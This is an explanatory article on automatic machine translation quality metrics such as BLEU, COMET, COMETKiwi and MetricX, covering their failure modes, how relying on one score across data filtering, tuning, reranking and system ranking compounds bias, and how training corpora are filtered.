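# Automatic metrics in machine translation: filtering training data, ranking systems, and the risk of relying on one score

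## What translation quality scores are and which decisions rest on them

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one human language into another. An automatic metric is a program that gives a translation a numerical score for quality. Human judgement remains the most reliable test, but new models appear every month, and Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that human studies are too expensive and slow to keep up. Developers therefore rely on metrics for much of their evaluation. They also use the scores when building models, to choose training text, guide training and pick which of a model's drafts to keep.

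### From matching words to predicting ratings

A translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences or documents paired with their translations. Some corpora come from institutions that publish in several languages, such as the European Parliament. Others come from web crawls, where software has guessed which sentences correspond. For testing, developers usually want a reference, a trusted translation, normally by a professional, to compare with the system's output. However, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human references reached the top group in only six of the 15 translation directions that had them.

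The older metrics are lexical. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the output and reference share, and chrF does the same with characters. Both take little compute and are easy to check by hand, but they penalise a good translation that uses different words from the reference. Juraska and colleagues give the example of a Czech sentence with the English reference "It was like having felt a draught from a grave." The system wrote "draft" instead of "draught". This is only a spelling variant, but BLEU treats it as a wrong word, so no run that contains it counts as a match. Such mismatches are common because modern systems paraphrase freely.

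A learned metric replaces the counting with a neural network trained to predict the rating a person would give. Its predictions therefore depend on who rated the training data and how they rated it.

### The human ratings behind the scores

Most public ratings come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference in 2016, according to WMT's *The Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025). WMT centres on shared tasks in which organisers release texts that no system has seen, teams submit translations, and annotators judge them. The 2025 general task compared 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 models and online services that the organisers added. A companion task tests metrics against the human judgements. For the 2026 edition, WMT (2026) planned to have human annotators judge nearly all systems and to publish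 no preliminary automatic ranking.

WMT has used three rating methods over the past decade. In direct assessment (DA), an annotator, often not a professional translator, scores a segment of text from 0 to 100. DA ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs, and *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen et al., 2024) calls them the most abundant source of training data for metrics. They are also noisy, because one annotator may give 70 to a segment that another would give 85. Developers often correct for this by rescaling each annotator's scores to a common average and spread.

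In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional annotators mark every error and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A minor error generally adds one point to the segment's score and a major error adds five. A segment with two minor errors and one major error scores 7, and a perfect one scores 0. Earlier WMT data capped the total at 25, but WMT removed the cap when segments grew from sentences to paragraphs. WMT's result tables show the totals with a minus sign so that higher is better. MQM annotation is slow and expensive, and is available for only a few language pairs.

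Error Span Annotation (ESA), in use at WMT since 2024, is a compromise between detailed error annotation and direct scoring. Annotators mark errors as minor or major without sorting them into categories, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. WMT (2026) has since adopted a contrastive version that shows annotators three outputs at once.

None of these methods gives a definitive score. For most translation directions, Kocmi and colleagues had the ESA annotators rate a common set of texts and measured how well their ratings correlated (1 is perfect correlation, 0 is none). The correlation was 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for English to Chinese. Noise in such ratings affects any metric trained on them and any test that treats them as the right answer.

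### How COMET and COMETKiwi work

COMET, the best-known learned metric, came from the translation company Unbabel. In the main design that Rei, Stewart and colleagues describe in *COMET*, the metric takes three texts: the source *s*, the system's output *h* (for "hypothesis") and the reference *r*. Each goes separately through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors, or lists of numbers. The original encoder was XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on many languages by filling in hidden words. It produces a vector for each word or piece of a word at each of its layers. COMET combines the vectors from all layers, using weights fitted in training, then averages over the words to get one vector per text.

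Simple arithmetic then compares the vectors. COMET multiplies *h* by *s* and *h* by *r*, entry by entry, and takes the absolute differences |*h* − *s*| and |*h* − *r*|. If the output's vector began (0.9, 0.2) and the reference's (0.8, 0.3), the products would be 0.72 and 0.06 and the differences 0.1 and 0.1. The four results, strung together with *h* and *r* themselves, form one long vector:

x = (h, r, h⊙s, h⊙r, |h − s|, |h − r|)

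Here ⊙ stands for the entry-by-entry product. The list does not include the source vector on its own. Rei and colleagues tried adding it, but it helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by a negligible amount on average. They attribute this to pretrained encoders aligning different languages poorly, so that most of the useful information comes from the reference.

The last part is a regressor, a small network that maps x to a single number. Developers train the whole model on translations with human ratings, adjusting it to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and those ratings. Nobody gives the model a definition of a good translation, so the score is an estimate of the rating annotators would have given.

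The estimate was good enough to replace word matching. Rei and colleagues used pairs of translations from WMT 2019 that human raters had judged clearly different in quality. For English to German, BLEU gave the higher score to the translation the raters preferred in about 62% of pairs. A COMET model trained on only 12,000 rated translations, all of customer-support messages, did so in about 70%.

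*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) introduces COMETKiwi, the member of the family that works without a reference, a task known as quality estimation (QE). COMETKiwi joins source and translation into one sequence and encodes them together, whereas COMET encodes its texts separately and compares the results. Joint encoding lets the network relate a source word directly to its translation. COMETKiwi again blends the encoder's layers, takes the vector at the first position as a summary of the pair, and passes it through a two-layer network to get the score. A variant labels each translated word OK or BAD. The developers first trained the models on about 657,000 DA-rated translations in 24 language pairs, with references as extra input, and then adapted them to scoring without references. In *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) improved the metric's correlation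 with human ratings by up to 10 points.

COMETKiwi works without a reference, so it can score text that nobody has translated by hand, including millions of sentence pairs from the web. But it has no trusted text in the target language to compare a translation with.

### Other metrics and their scales

Google's MetricX follows MQM in giving worse translations higher scores. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) presents a version whose scores run from 0 to 25. A single model can use the source, the reference or both, because its training examples came in all three forms. The developers also added made-up bad translations to the training data and assigned them scores: 25 for a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, 1 for missing final punctuation, and 5 to 25 for a translation with part of the text cut off. Given a translation and a truncated copy of it, the 2023 version had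 scored the complete one as better only 58% of the time, compared with 96% for the main 2024 version. MetricX-25 adds to the input the names of the two languages and a label for the type of rating wanted, MQM or ESA, and its scores are not capped at 25.

xCOMET, a later relative of COMET, marks the stretches of text it classifies as errors as well as giving a score. LLM judges need no special training at all: a developer prompts a general-purpose large language model to rate a translation, list its errors or choose between two candidates. One such prompt, GEMBA-ESA, imitates the ESA method.

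| Metric | Input besides the translation | Output | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | Reference | Degree of overlap | Usually 0 to 100, higher is better |
| COMET | Source and reference | One number | About 0 to 1, higher is better |
| COMETKiwi | Source | One number; some versions label words | About 0 to 1, higher is better |
| xCOMET | Source, with or without reference | One number and error spans | 0 to 1, higher is better |
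| MetricX-24 | Source, reference or both | One number | 0 to 25, lower is better |
| GEMBA-ESA | Source and name of target language | One number from an LLM | 0 to 100, higher is better |
| Pairwise LLM judge | Source and a rival translation | Win, loss or tie | None |

A COMET score can't be read as the percentage of a translation that is correct. Zouhar and colleagues got 0.84 for a real English to German system, but they also got 0.34 for a file of empty lines. Scores from different versions of a metric aren't comparable either. The 2022 COMETKiwi gave the same system 0.80, while a larger 2023 model gave professional reference translations an average of 0.55 when Kocmi and colleagues checked it on other texts.

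### Segments and systems

Nearly all these metrics score one segment at a time. A segment used to be a sentence, but at WMT in 2025 it was one or more paragraphs, about 100 words on average. To score a whole system, evaluators usually average its segment scores over a test set.

A system's average score can be sound even when many of its individual segment scores are poor. If a metric scores some segments too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel over several hundred segments. Juraska and colleagues tested MetricX-25 on English to German data from 2024. It agreed with human judges on 55% of comparisons between single translations and reached 86% on a measure of agreement about whole systems. The two measures treat ties and near-ties differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

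Averaging scores does not reduce an error that is always in the same direction. If a metric always scores translations with a certain kind of mistake too high, and a system often makes that mistake, its average score will be too high as well.

### Four decisions

The first decision is which data to train on. Web-crawled corpora contain mismatched and badly translated pairs, so developers score each pair and discard those below a threshold. COMETKiwi suits this task because it needs only a source and a translation, which is all the corpus provides. For WMT 2025, the organisers computed COMETKiwi scores for all the parallel training data they recommended and released the scores with the data. Fifteen submissions reported elaborate filtering, with techniques such as COMETKiwi or an LLM judge.

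Metrics are also used to tune models that can already translate. The model produces several versions of a sentence and learns to favour the better one. People could judge which version is better, but that is expensive, so a metric can be used instead. Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, takes its preferences from a QE model. Human evaluation as well as metrics confirmed its gains, so this substitution can work. Another 2025 entrant, Shy-hunyuan-MT, used xCOMET and an LLM judge as its training signal.

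One way to choose among a trained model's candidate translations is quality estimation (QE) re-ranking, which keeps the candidate with the highest QE score. Another is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which compares each candidate with all the others as if they were references and keeps the one closest to the rest. Eleven of the 36 teams at WMT 2025 reported MBR decoding, and nine mentioned quality estimation separately.

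Choosing the best of several translations of one text is hard for a metric because the differences are small and scores aren't averaged over many texts. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used human-rated WMT 2025 data to test how often different methods picked the best of eight translations of each source text. Random choice would succeed about 12.5% of the time. For English to Chinese, the strongest COMETKiwi model succeeded 14.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4, comparing candidates two at a time, 22.2%. For English to Russian, the best LLM judge reached 37%, and no metric with a reported figure exceeded 17.5%.

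Annotators' ratings agreed only weakly in both directions, which accounts for some of the shortfall but cannot explain why the judges did so much better than the metrics on the same data. The judges take more computation. Eight candidates need 56 comparisons, because each pair is judged in both orders, while a metric needs to compute only eight scores.

The last decision is which system is best. Developers compare average scores in their papers, and WMT's organisers have used a combination of metrics called AutoRank, which in 2025 included a COMETKiwi model, to decide which systems human annotators would see. How closely such rankings match human ones is a separate question from how well a metric scores single translations because, as explained above, averaging improves reliability only when ranking systems.

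### One score in all four places

Suppose a team is building a system to translate English into Egyptian Arabic and relies on COMETKiwi throughout. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems translating in this direction tend to drift into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and that QE metrics would probably miss this because they typically receive no label for the target language. COMETKiwi computes its sentence score from only the source and the translation, so a faithful translation into the wrong variety of Arabic can score well.

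When the team filters its corpus, pairs in Modern Standard Arabic pass the threshold, and the model learns from them. In tuning, the model produces two versions of a sentence, one in Egyptian with a small slip and one in flawless Modern Standard Arabic. The second gets the higher score, so training pushes the model further towards Modern Standard Arabic. At translation time, the model produces eight candidates, and the one with the highest score is chosen, which repeats the same bias. It also adds to the problem, because the top candidate is often the one whose score is most inflated. Finally, the team compares its system with a rival that writes real Egyptian, and the team's system gets the higher COMETKiwi score.

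The score rose at every stage, so the team had no warning, though a speaker of Egyptian Arabic would have noticed the problem on the first page. Using a different version of the metric for the final comparison might not have helped much, because the 2023 COMETKiwi models build on the 2022 one and could well share its fault.

The example is invented, but the 2025 results for this direction look much like it. Human annotators gave each of the four systems that AutoRank placed highest less than 4 points out of 100, and gave 77 to GPT-4.1, which AutoRank had placed lower. Output in the wrong language variety is probably part of the reason. At least three of the four systems had also used metrics in tuning or in choosing their outputs. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that this practice could bias an automatic ranking.

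## Testing whether a score works for the languages and text at hand

The team in the Egyptian Arabic example could have found the fault beforehand by comparing COMETKiwi's scores for the same sentences in Egyptian and in Modern Standard Arabic. Such checks need only text whose quality the tester already knows. They matter most for languages with few rated translations, where nobody can predict how a metric will behave. Lavie (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, still called robustness across diverse languages a major challenge.

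### Software version, precision and reporting

The first thing to check is whether the software computes the score properly. Zouhar and colleagues ran one COMET model on the same translations under two releases of the COMET software. For English to German, the old release gave 0.796 and the newer one 0.837. For English to Chinese, the old release gave the higher score, 0.911 against 0.862. A user can get the old release without noticing, because it is the newest one that can be installed with Python 3.7, a discontinued version of the programming language.

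Numerical precision matters less, down to 16 bits. Storing the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 left the scores unchanged to three significant figures, and for English to German it cut the computing time on a graphics card from 113 seconds to 55. Using 8 bits on an ordinary processor made the metric much less reliable. The average English to German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, which on its own would suggest better translations, but pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric orders as human judges do, fell from 88.5% to 38.5%.

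Readers can't spot such problems unless a paper names its setup. Zouhar and colleagues examined 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that at least 12% reported COMET scores without naming the model. They offer sacreCOMET, a small program that prints the model, software versions and precision as a one-line signature to publish with the score. Readers can then see a mismatch, though the program doesn't correct it.

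### Empty, unrelated and wrong-language output

A human annotator would give an empty translation zero, but a file of empty lines scored 0.34 with COMET, and COMETKiwi can score them even higher. For German to English, empty lines averaged 0.537 with COMETKiwi, compared with 0.794 for a real system. Fluent English sentences unrelated to the source averaged 0.447, lower than the empty lines. Eight of the real system's 550 translations scored below an empty line for the same source.

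The score for an empty translation also varied with the source sentence, so the metric had evidently learned which source sentences tend to get good ratings. Zouhar and colleagues advise setting the score for empty output to zero before averaging, and running BLEU or chrF alongside to catch similar failures.

Output in the wrong language is harder to notice. In another test they replaced a system's Russian translations with its Ukrainian or Chinese translations of the same English text, and kept the Russian references:

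| Output scored as Russian | COMET score |
|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 |
| Unrelated Russian sentences | 0.463 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 |

A system that produced only Ukrainian would lose less than 0.06 from its score. COMETKiwi doesn't even have the reference as a clue to the right language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identifier and giving zero to output in an unexpected language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) manually compared automatic scores with human judgement and confirmed that language identification catches such output. For Egyptian Arabic, the identifier would have to tell two varieties of Arabic apart.

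These faults persisted in 2025. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, gave metrics pairs of flawed Japanese-to-Chinese translations, one entirely in English and the other mixing English with Chinese. COMETKiwi scored the all-English version higher in 17 of 18 cases. MetricX-25 did so in 16, even though it had a Chinese reference and accepts language names as input. The LLM-based metric mr7.2.1 scored the mixed version higher every time. Eighteen segments is a small sample, but results this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance.

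Some metrics also still scored empty output too high. MetricX-25 placed it around the middle of its range, and mr7.2.1, which usually gave it very low scores, put a few cases in the top half. Knowles and colleagues also scored the output of six weak translation systems, the worst of which produced almost pure nonsense. COMETKiwi and MetricX-25 did not reliably rank the worst of these systems in the right order, and UvA-MT, a metric built on a language model's word probabilities, scored the nonsense about as high as good WMT entries. Developers usually test metrics on the strong systems that enter WMT, so good results there are weak evidence that a metric will work on a web corpus full of bad pairs.

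### Scores that reflect the training data

A learned metric can also pick up patterns in its training ratings that are unrelated to the translation it is scoring. In the WMT data up to 2023, average human ratings ranged from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that range comes from which systems were entered. To test whether a metric learns such differences, Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET several times with some of the English to Chinese ratings removed. The model trained without the lowest quarter of those ratings gave a fixed set of translations an average score of 0.789, while the model trained without the highest quarter gave the same translations an average of 0.751.

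A COMET score of 0.80 doesn't mean the same thing for translation into Chinese as for translation into German, so an average over many directions mixes different scales. Zouhar and colleagues suggest also reporting the number of directions in which one system beats another.

Zouhar and colleagues looked for a similar bias by domain, meaning the type or origin of a text. The average human rating in their training data had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021, so they put the year in front of each translation and retrained the metric. The same test set then scored 0.737 when labelled "2019" and 0.749 when labelled "2021". Real translations carry no such label, but a subject or style that often went with high ratings could have the same effect. They suggest that disguising a biomedical translation as news could raise its score, though they did not test this.

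Translationese, the stiff wording typical of translated text, affects scores more than system rankings. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the usual English-to-German references with heavily paraphrased ones, COMET scores dropped sharply, but the order of the systems barely changed and pairwise accuracy stayed at 92.4%. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the systems' outputs, which changed COMETKiwi's ranking more than COMET's. This second result is weaker because nobody checked whether the paraphrases were as good as the originals.

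### Nine evaluators in 41,412 directions

Zouhar and colleagues worked mainly with English, German and Chinese. Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed far more languages in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*. They used FLORES-200, a collection of sentences that professionals translated into many languages. Its 204 language varieties give 204 × 203 = 41,412 translation directions. They scored all the sentence pairs, more than 83 million, with nine evaluators that need no reference translation. They reasoned that professional translations are good, so an evaluator that scores them low in some direction is a doubtful filter for that direction.

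Besides metrics from the COMET and MetricX families, the nine included ReMedy, which was trained on human preferences between translations, and Bicleaner, a tool for cleaning parallel corpora. The other four were LLM judges: M-Prometheus and three sizes of the general-purpose model Qwen3. Ibrahim and colleagues converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Lower raw MetricX scores are better, so they used 1 − score/25 for that metric. An evaluator "wins" a translation direction if it gives the professional translations the highest average score.

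| Evaluator | Average score | Directions won | Languages in its documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.62 | 21.3% | 101 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 29.0% | 119 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 4.1% | 119 |
| ReMedy | 0.55 | 39.5% | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.49 | 1.1% | 119 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.48 | 4.4% | 30 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.33 | 0.1% | 99 |
| xCOMET | 0.32 | 0.1% | 99 |
| Bicleaner | 0.21 | 0.5% | 99 |

No evaluator came first in every direction, and in 48.5% of directions the winner led by less than 0.05. Language coverage made a large difference. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.85 where its documentation lists both languages, 0.65 where it lists only the target, and 0.41 where it lists only the source. The other evaluators' averages followed the same order. The target language probably matters more because an evaluator has to know it to tell whether a translation is fluent.

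Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a large multilingual corpus needs a different evaluator for different directions, an approach they call routing. If μ(m, d) is the average score that evaluator m gives to professional translations in direction d, the rule is:

m_d = the evaluator m with the highest μ(m, d)

keep a pair if its score from m_d is at least γ_d

The threshold γ_d also depends on the translation direction, because the same score can be high in one direction and low in another. In 18.3% of directions, professional translations averaged below 0.5 even with the evaluator that scored them highest. A universal cut-off of 0.5 would discard much of the good text in those directions.

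Their framework separately checks whether two sentences express the same content at all. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and the more closely the two vectors align, the more likely the sentences are to match. This test did include wrong answers, because the model had to pick the true translation out of all the target-language sentences. It earned 1 for ranking the translation first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Harrier had the best average score, 0.963, but was the best choice in fewer than half of the 6,654 translation directions tested. Jina-v3 had the lowest average of the four models, 0.828, but still came first in 1,540 directions.

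### What a test without bad translations can show

A basic weakness of the quality test is that an evaluator giving every sentence pair 1.0 would win all 41,412 directions, and the routing rule would always choose it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that FLORES-200 has no human quality ratings and contains only good translations, so they did not measure agreement with human judges. They treat a high score on professional translations as necessary but not sufficient for reliability.

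Even that claim is too strong. A filter works only if good translations score higher than bad ones, and this design can't measure that difference. An evaluator that gives good translations 0.4 and bad ones 0.1 would be an excellent filter with a threshold of 0.25, while one that gives both 0.9 would be useless.

The scales differ too. COMETKiwi's average of 0.33 is far below MetricX's 0.62, but the 2023 COMETKiwi also gave low scores to WMT's professional references, so part of the difference is probably due to how the two metrics use their range. Even 0.62 is a low score, since it corresponds to 9.4 error points on MetricX's own scale, the equivalent of almost two major errors per professionally translated sentence.

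ReMedy's 39.5% is the figure most open to doubt. Its documentation lists only 36 languages, and Ibrahim and colleagues had to modify the software to make it accept the rest. In their analysis of coverage, ReMedy won 16,133 directions, but its documentation lists both languages for only 665 of them. ReMedy may work well on unfamiliar languages, or it may be giving high scores to text it cannot evaluate. Only a test that includes bad translations could show which. The ranking of the Qwen3 models is also uncertain, because the smallest scored 32 sentence pairs in each prompt while the larger ones scored 16 and 8. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave the smallest fewer pairs at a time, it lost its advantage.

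A plain average of all nine evaluators reached 0.463, the median 0.484, and an average weighted toward the higher-scoring evaluators 0.503, all well below MetricX alone. Ibrahim and colleagues say that weak evaluators diluted the signal of strong ones. On this measure, weak evaluators were almost bound to lower the plain average's result, since 0.463 is the average of the nine averages in the table. Averaging might still separate good translations from bad ones better than a single evaluator does, because independent errors partly cancel, but the experiment did not test that.

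Using only evaluators whose documentation lists both languages raised the best combined score to 0.718. Qwen3-4B alone scored 0.850, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers 19,744 translation directions and the second covers 14,762.

The survey is most useful as a warning. If an evaluator scores professional translations much lower in one direction than in others, someone should check that direction before filtering its data. Routing is still sensible, as long as each evaluator is chosen for how well it separates good pairs from bad.

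### Scripts and tokenisers

One reason for uneven scores is the tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces before a neural network processes it. Its list of pieces comes from a training corpus, and if that corpus is mostly in the Latin alphabet, it tends to break words in other scripts into many short fragments. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, tested whether the writing system changes a COMET score. They took 1,400 expert-rated translations from English into each of five Indian languages and converted the translations and references into Latin letters, keeping the wording and the human ratings the same.

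Converting text in five Indian languages to Latin letters lowered COMET's average scores in four of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gujarati lost 15 points, Malayalam 14, Tamil 7 and Hindi 3, while Marathi gained 1. One flawless Malayalam translation fell from 94.4 to 56.2. COMET's agreement with human annotators fell in all five languages. In Tamil, the rank correlation dropped from 0.63 to 0.24. The correlations for lexical metrics fell by less than 0.07 on the same converted text, so conversion errors are unlikely to be the main cause. However, annotators did not rate the romanised versions. People do write Indian languages in Latin letters, so a developer could meet this problem in ordinary use.

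Salvin and Hingmire also report that script explains 22.9% of the variation in COMET scores on the unconverted text. This figure comes from comparing Hindi and Marathi, which share the Devanagari script, with the other three languages. But the annotators gave the worst severity grade to 43% of the Hindi and Marathi segments and only 13% of the others, so some of the 22.9% probably reflects worse translations. The conversion experiment is better evidence because it compares each translation with itself.

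Any metric can have two distinct faults. It may use a different range of scores for each language, or it may put the translations within one language in the wrong order. Rescaling can correct the first fault. COMET-QN replaces each score with the score at the same percentile in a shared distribution, so a translation that scores higher than 80% of its group gets the same number in every language and script. This raised the correlation with human ratings, measured across all groups together, from 0.300 to 0.399.

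Neither rescaling nor direction-specific thresholds can fix the second fault, because both leave the order unchanged. COMET-QN also assumes that all the groups are equally good, and where they aren't, it removes the real difference along with the false one. The severity grades suggest that quality did differ among these five languages.

At worst, a tokeniser loses the text altogether. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) reports that the tokeniser of mBERT, an older multilingual model, replaced 87.9% of its pieces of Odia text with the same "unknown" marker, without raising an error. The experiment concerned language models, but a metric with that tokeniser would receive almost the same input for a good Odia translation and a bad one. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, an online copy of the conference programme, lists a 2026 paper by Mishra, Sharma and Khetarpaul titled *Translation Metrics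 Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes*. A user can check for this problem in a few minutes by running a page of text through the metric's tokeniser, counting the unknown pieces, and seeing whether the rest can be turned back into the original.

Other metrics may do better in these languages. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) compares 29 metrics with human judgements in six Indian languages. LLM judges agreed best with people, both on single texts and on whole systems. According to Lavie, large LLMs also did well on whole systems at WMT in 2025, but reference-based metrics beat them on single segments, so a judge that works well in one setting still needs to be tested in another.

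### Length, omissions, direction and gender

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, identified a systematic bias in quality estimation metrics against longer text. A tester can check for this by joining two good sentence pairs into one. If joined pairs regularly score below both of their parts, the metric is penalising length. A filter that uses such a metric would discard too many long pairs, and re-ranking with it might favour translations that omit content.

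Metrics can also treat missing text and added text differently. In *DEMETR* (2022), a test of metrics on deliberately damaged translations, COMET scored the undamaged version higher in 99.1% of cases where the damage was a repetition. The 2023 version of MetricX often failed to give truncated copies a lower score. These are different metrics tested on different texts, so the results don't show that either one handles missing text worse than added text.

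A proper comparison damages the same sentence in two ways, once by omission and once by addition. *XQ-MEval* (2026) describes a method in which an LLM chooses a part of the translation, then either deletes a phrase that carries important information or adds information that was not there. Researchers have since begun to study the asymmetry between omissions and additions in its own right, and the WMT 2026 programme includes an audit of it by Maksim Silchenko.

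A metric's results in one translation direction don't necessarily hold in reverse. In tests by Zouhar and colleagues, COMETKiwi gave empty lines 0.315 for English to German but 0.537 for German to English. Isaac Thompson makes the general claim in the title of another WMT 2026 paper, *AmanaMT: Translation Direction Predicts Automatic Metric Reliability*. A team that has tested a metric only on translation out of English should test it again before using it on translation into English. Spelling conventions can also matter. Knowles and colleagues found that one COMET-based metric, Polycand-2, scored American spelling above British in 16 of 20 otherwise identical sentences.

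A similar paired test can check for gender bias. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she", so a Turkish sentence about a doctor may have two equally correct English translations. If a metric consistently scores the "he" version higher for doctors and the "she" version higher for nurses, it favors a stereotype, and a model tuned on its scores may learn to do the same. Machine Translate lists a WMT 2026 paper by Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues that benchmarks metrics for gender bias across occupations.

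The kind of text matters as much as the language. The manual comparison in *Omnilingual MT* showed that metrics gave higher scores to literal translations and misjudged sentences whose meaning depended on the rest of the paragraph. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues collected 7,530 human scores for translations of text full of non-literal expressions, such as social media posts and literature. They found that traditional metrics were inaccurate on this text and that LLM judges also had limits, including inconsistent scores. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) consider it unclear whether sentence-level metrics capture the quality of whole documents at all, and they offer a method for building test documents in contrasting versions.

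### A small test set to build before use

A practitioner can check for the worst of these faults with about 200 source sentences from the kind of text the project will handle, each paired with a good translation that a fluent speaker has checked. A short script can then make three bad versions of each pair.

| Version | How to make it | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Good translation | Use the checked translation | Unusually low scores for a language, script or text type |
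| Shuffled pair | Match each source with the translation of another source of similar length | High scores for fluent text with the wrong meaning |
| Copy of the source | Submit the source text as its own translation | No check on the target language |
| Truncated output | Delete the last third of the translation | Tolerance of missing text |

An empty line is easy to add to the test. If text in a related language or variety could get in by mistake, the test should also include a set of translations into it. A metric that uses references needs a second good translation of each source to serve as the reference. Otherwise the good translation being tested would be identical to its reference and would too easily get the highest score.

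For each kind of damage, the tester counts how often the good version scores higher than the damaged version of the same pair, with a tie counting as half. A metric that gave every translation the same high score would get 50%, the same as guessing. With 200 sources, a result of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A metric that gets 99% on shuffled pairs and 60% on truncated output could remove mismatched pairs from a corpus, but it would need a separate check on length.

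Filtering is harder because it applies one threshold to many different source sentences. The tester should also compare every good translation with every damaged one, which takes 40,000 comparisons for each kind of damage. If the good translation scores higher much less often than it does in matched pairs, the score depends heavily on the source sentence, and no single threshold will work well.

Text copied from the source can be correct, since names, numbers and web links can be the same in both languages. A lexical metric may not be a safe backup for detecting copies either. *Evaluating Extremely Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) warns that chrF++, a variant of chrF, may reward copying between Indian languages. Comparing the source and translation directly is safer.

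These versions are all crude, so a metric that passes may still miss a wrong negation or a mistranslated drug name. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) provides ready-made examples of 68 kinds of subtler error, and WMT runs a task in which participants build new examples that current metrics misjudge. Deciding between two strong systems also takes human ratings and statistical tests. The set is small enough to run again whenever the model, software release, precision or prompt changes.

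## Filtering a training corpus with a quality score

A metric that passes these tests can help clean a training corpus, but developers rarely run one on raw web text. Crawled text is full of duplicates, menus, tables of figures, pages in the wrong language and sentences that alignment software has paired by mistake. Tools that need less computation remove most of this. A typical pipeline therefore runs its checks in order from least to most computation, which leaves fewer pairs for the large neural network at the end.

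### Duplicates, rules and language identification

Deduplication usually comes early. A program computes a short fingerprint for each sentence pair and keeps one pair per fingerprint. This takes little longer than reading the file, and it prevents a cookie notice that appears on 10,000 websites from counting 10,000 times in training. At this stage, developers also remove training sentences that appear in their test sets, because a model trained on test sentences gets an inflated score. Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) did both before training the small translation models for 19 African languages described in *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*.

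Some pipelines are stricter, such as the one in *Get away with less* (2026), which drops every pair in which a sentence has more than one translation. This rule and others cut Samanantar, an English–Hindi corpus, from 8 million pairs to 1.8 million without lowering the chrF++ score of the resulting system. The rule on multiple translations removes many alignment errors, but it also discards sentences that have two good translations. A model might have learned some variety from those, but that would do little to raise its chrF++ score.

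Surface rules compare the two sides of a pair without using their meaning. *MERIT* (2026), a paper on translation between Chinese and low-resource languages, describes five comparisons: length, number of tokens, punctuation, digits and variety of vocabulary. The length score is the smaller of |y|/|x| and |x|/|y|, so a sentence of 100 characters with a translation of 40 gets 0.4. These rules run on an ordinary processor and catch truncated text and many misaligned sentences.

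Languages differ in how much space they need and in how noisy their data is, so one length-ratio limit can't suit them all. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) allows ratios from 0.6 to 1.7 for Swahili, a wider range than for its other languages, because the Swahili sources are noisier. The filter is therefore loosest for the noisiest data, but a stricter one might have left too little Swahili to train on.

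The next step is language identification, in which a small classifier such as fastText labels each sentence with a language, again on an ordinary processor. Sloto, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Parallel Data Curation*, started from web documents that fastText had labelled Estonian or Lithuanian. Run on individual sentences, fastText gave the same label to only 36.9 million of the 53.2 million sentences from the Estonian documents and 47.0 million of the 63.5 million from the Lithuanian ones. Some of the rest were probably in the expected language, since a short sentence or a list of names gives a classifier little evidence.

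Many languages lack good tools of this kind. In *The Challenge of Finding Robust and Efficient Strategies for Training Machine Translation*, Aulamo, Virpioja and colleagues (2026) note that filtering may depend on resource-intensive, language-specific tools. They look instead at rules that need fewer resources, combined with curriculum learning, which changes the selection or order of the data during training.

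### Checking alignment with sentence embeddings

Developers next check whether the two sentences have the same content by comparing their vectors from an embedding model such as LASER or LaBSE. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* uses a cut-off of 0.80 for Swahili, slightly lower than for its other languages.

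Raw cosine has a weakness, because some sentences are close to a great many others. "Thank you for your visit" has near neighbours on every website, while a sentence about valve clearances has few. The margin score corrects for this by comparing a pair with its competitors:

margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) ÷ (average cosine of x and y with their nearest neighbours in the other language)

A pair with a cosine of 0.90 and neighbours averaging 0.89 has a margin of 1.01. Another pair with a cosine of 0.80 and neighbours averaging 0.70 has a margin of 1.14, so it ranks higher despite its lower cosine.

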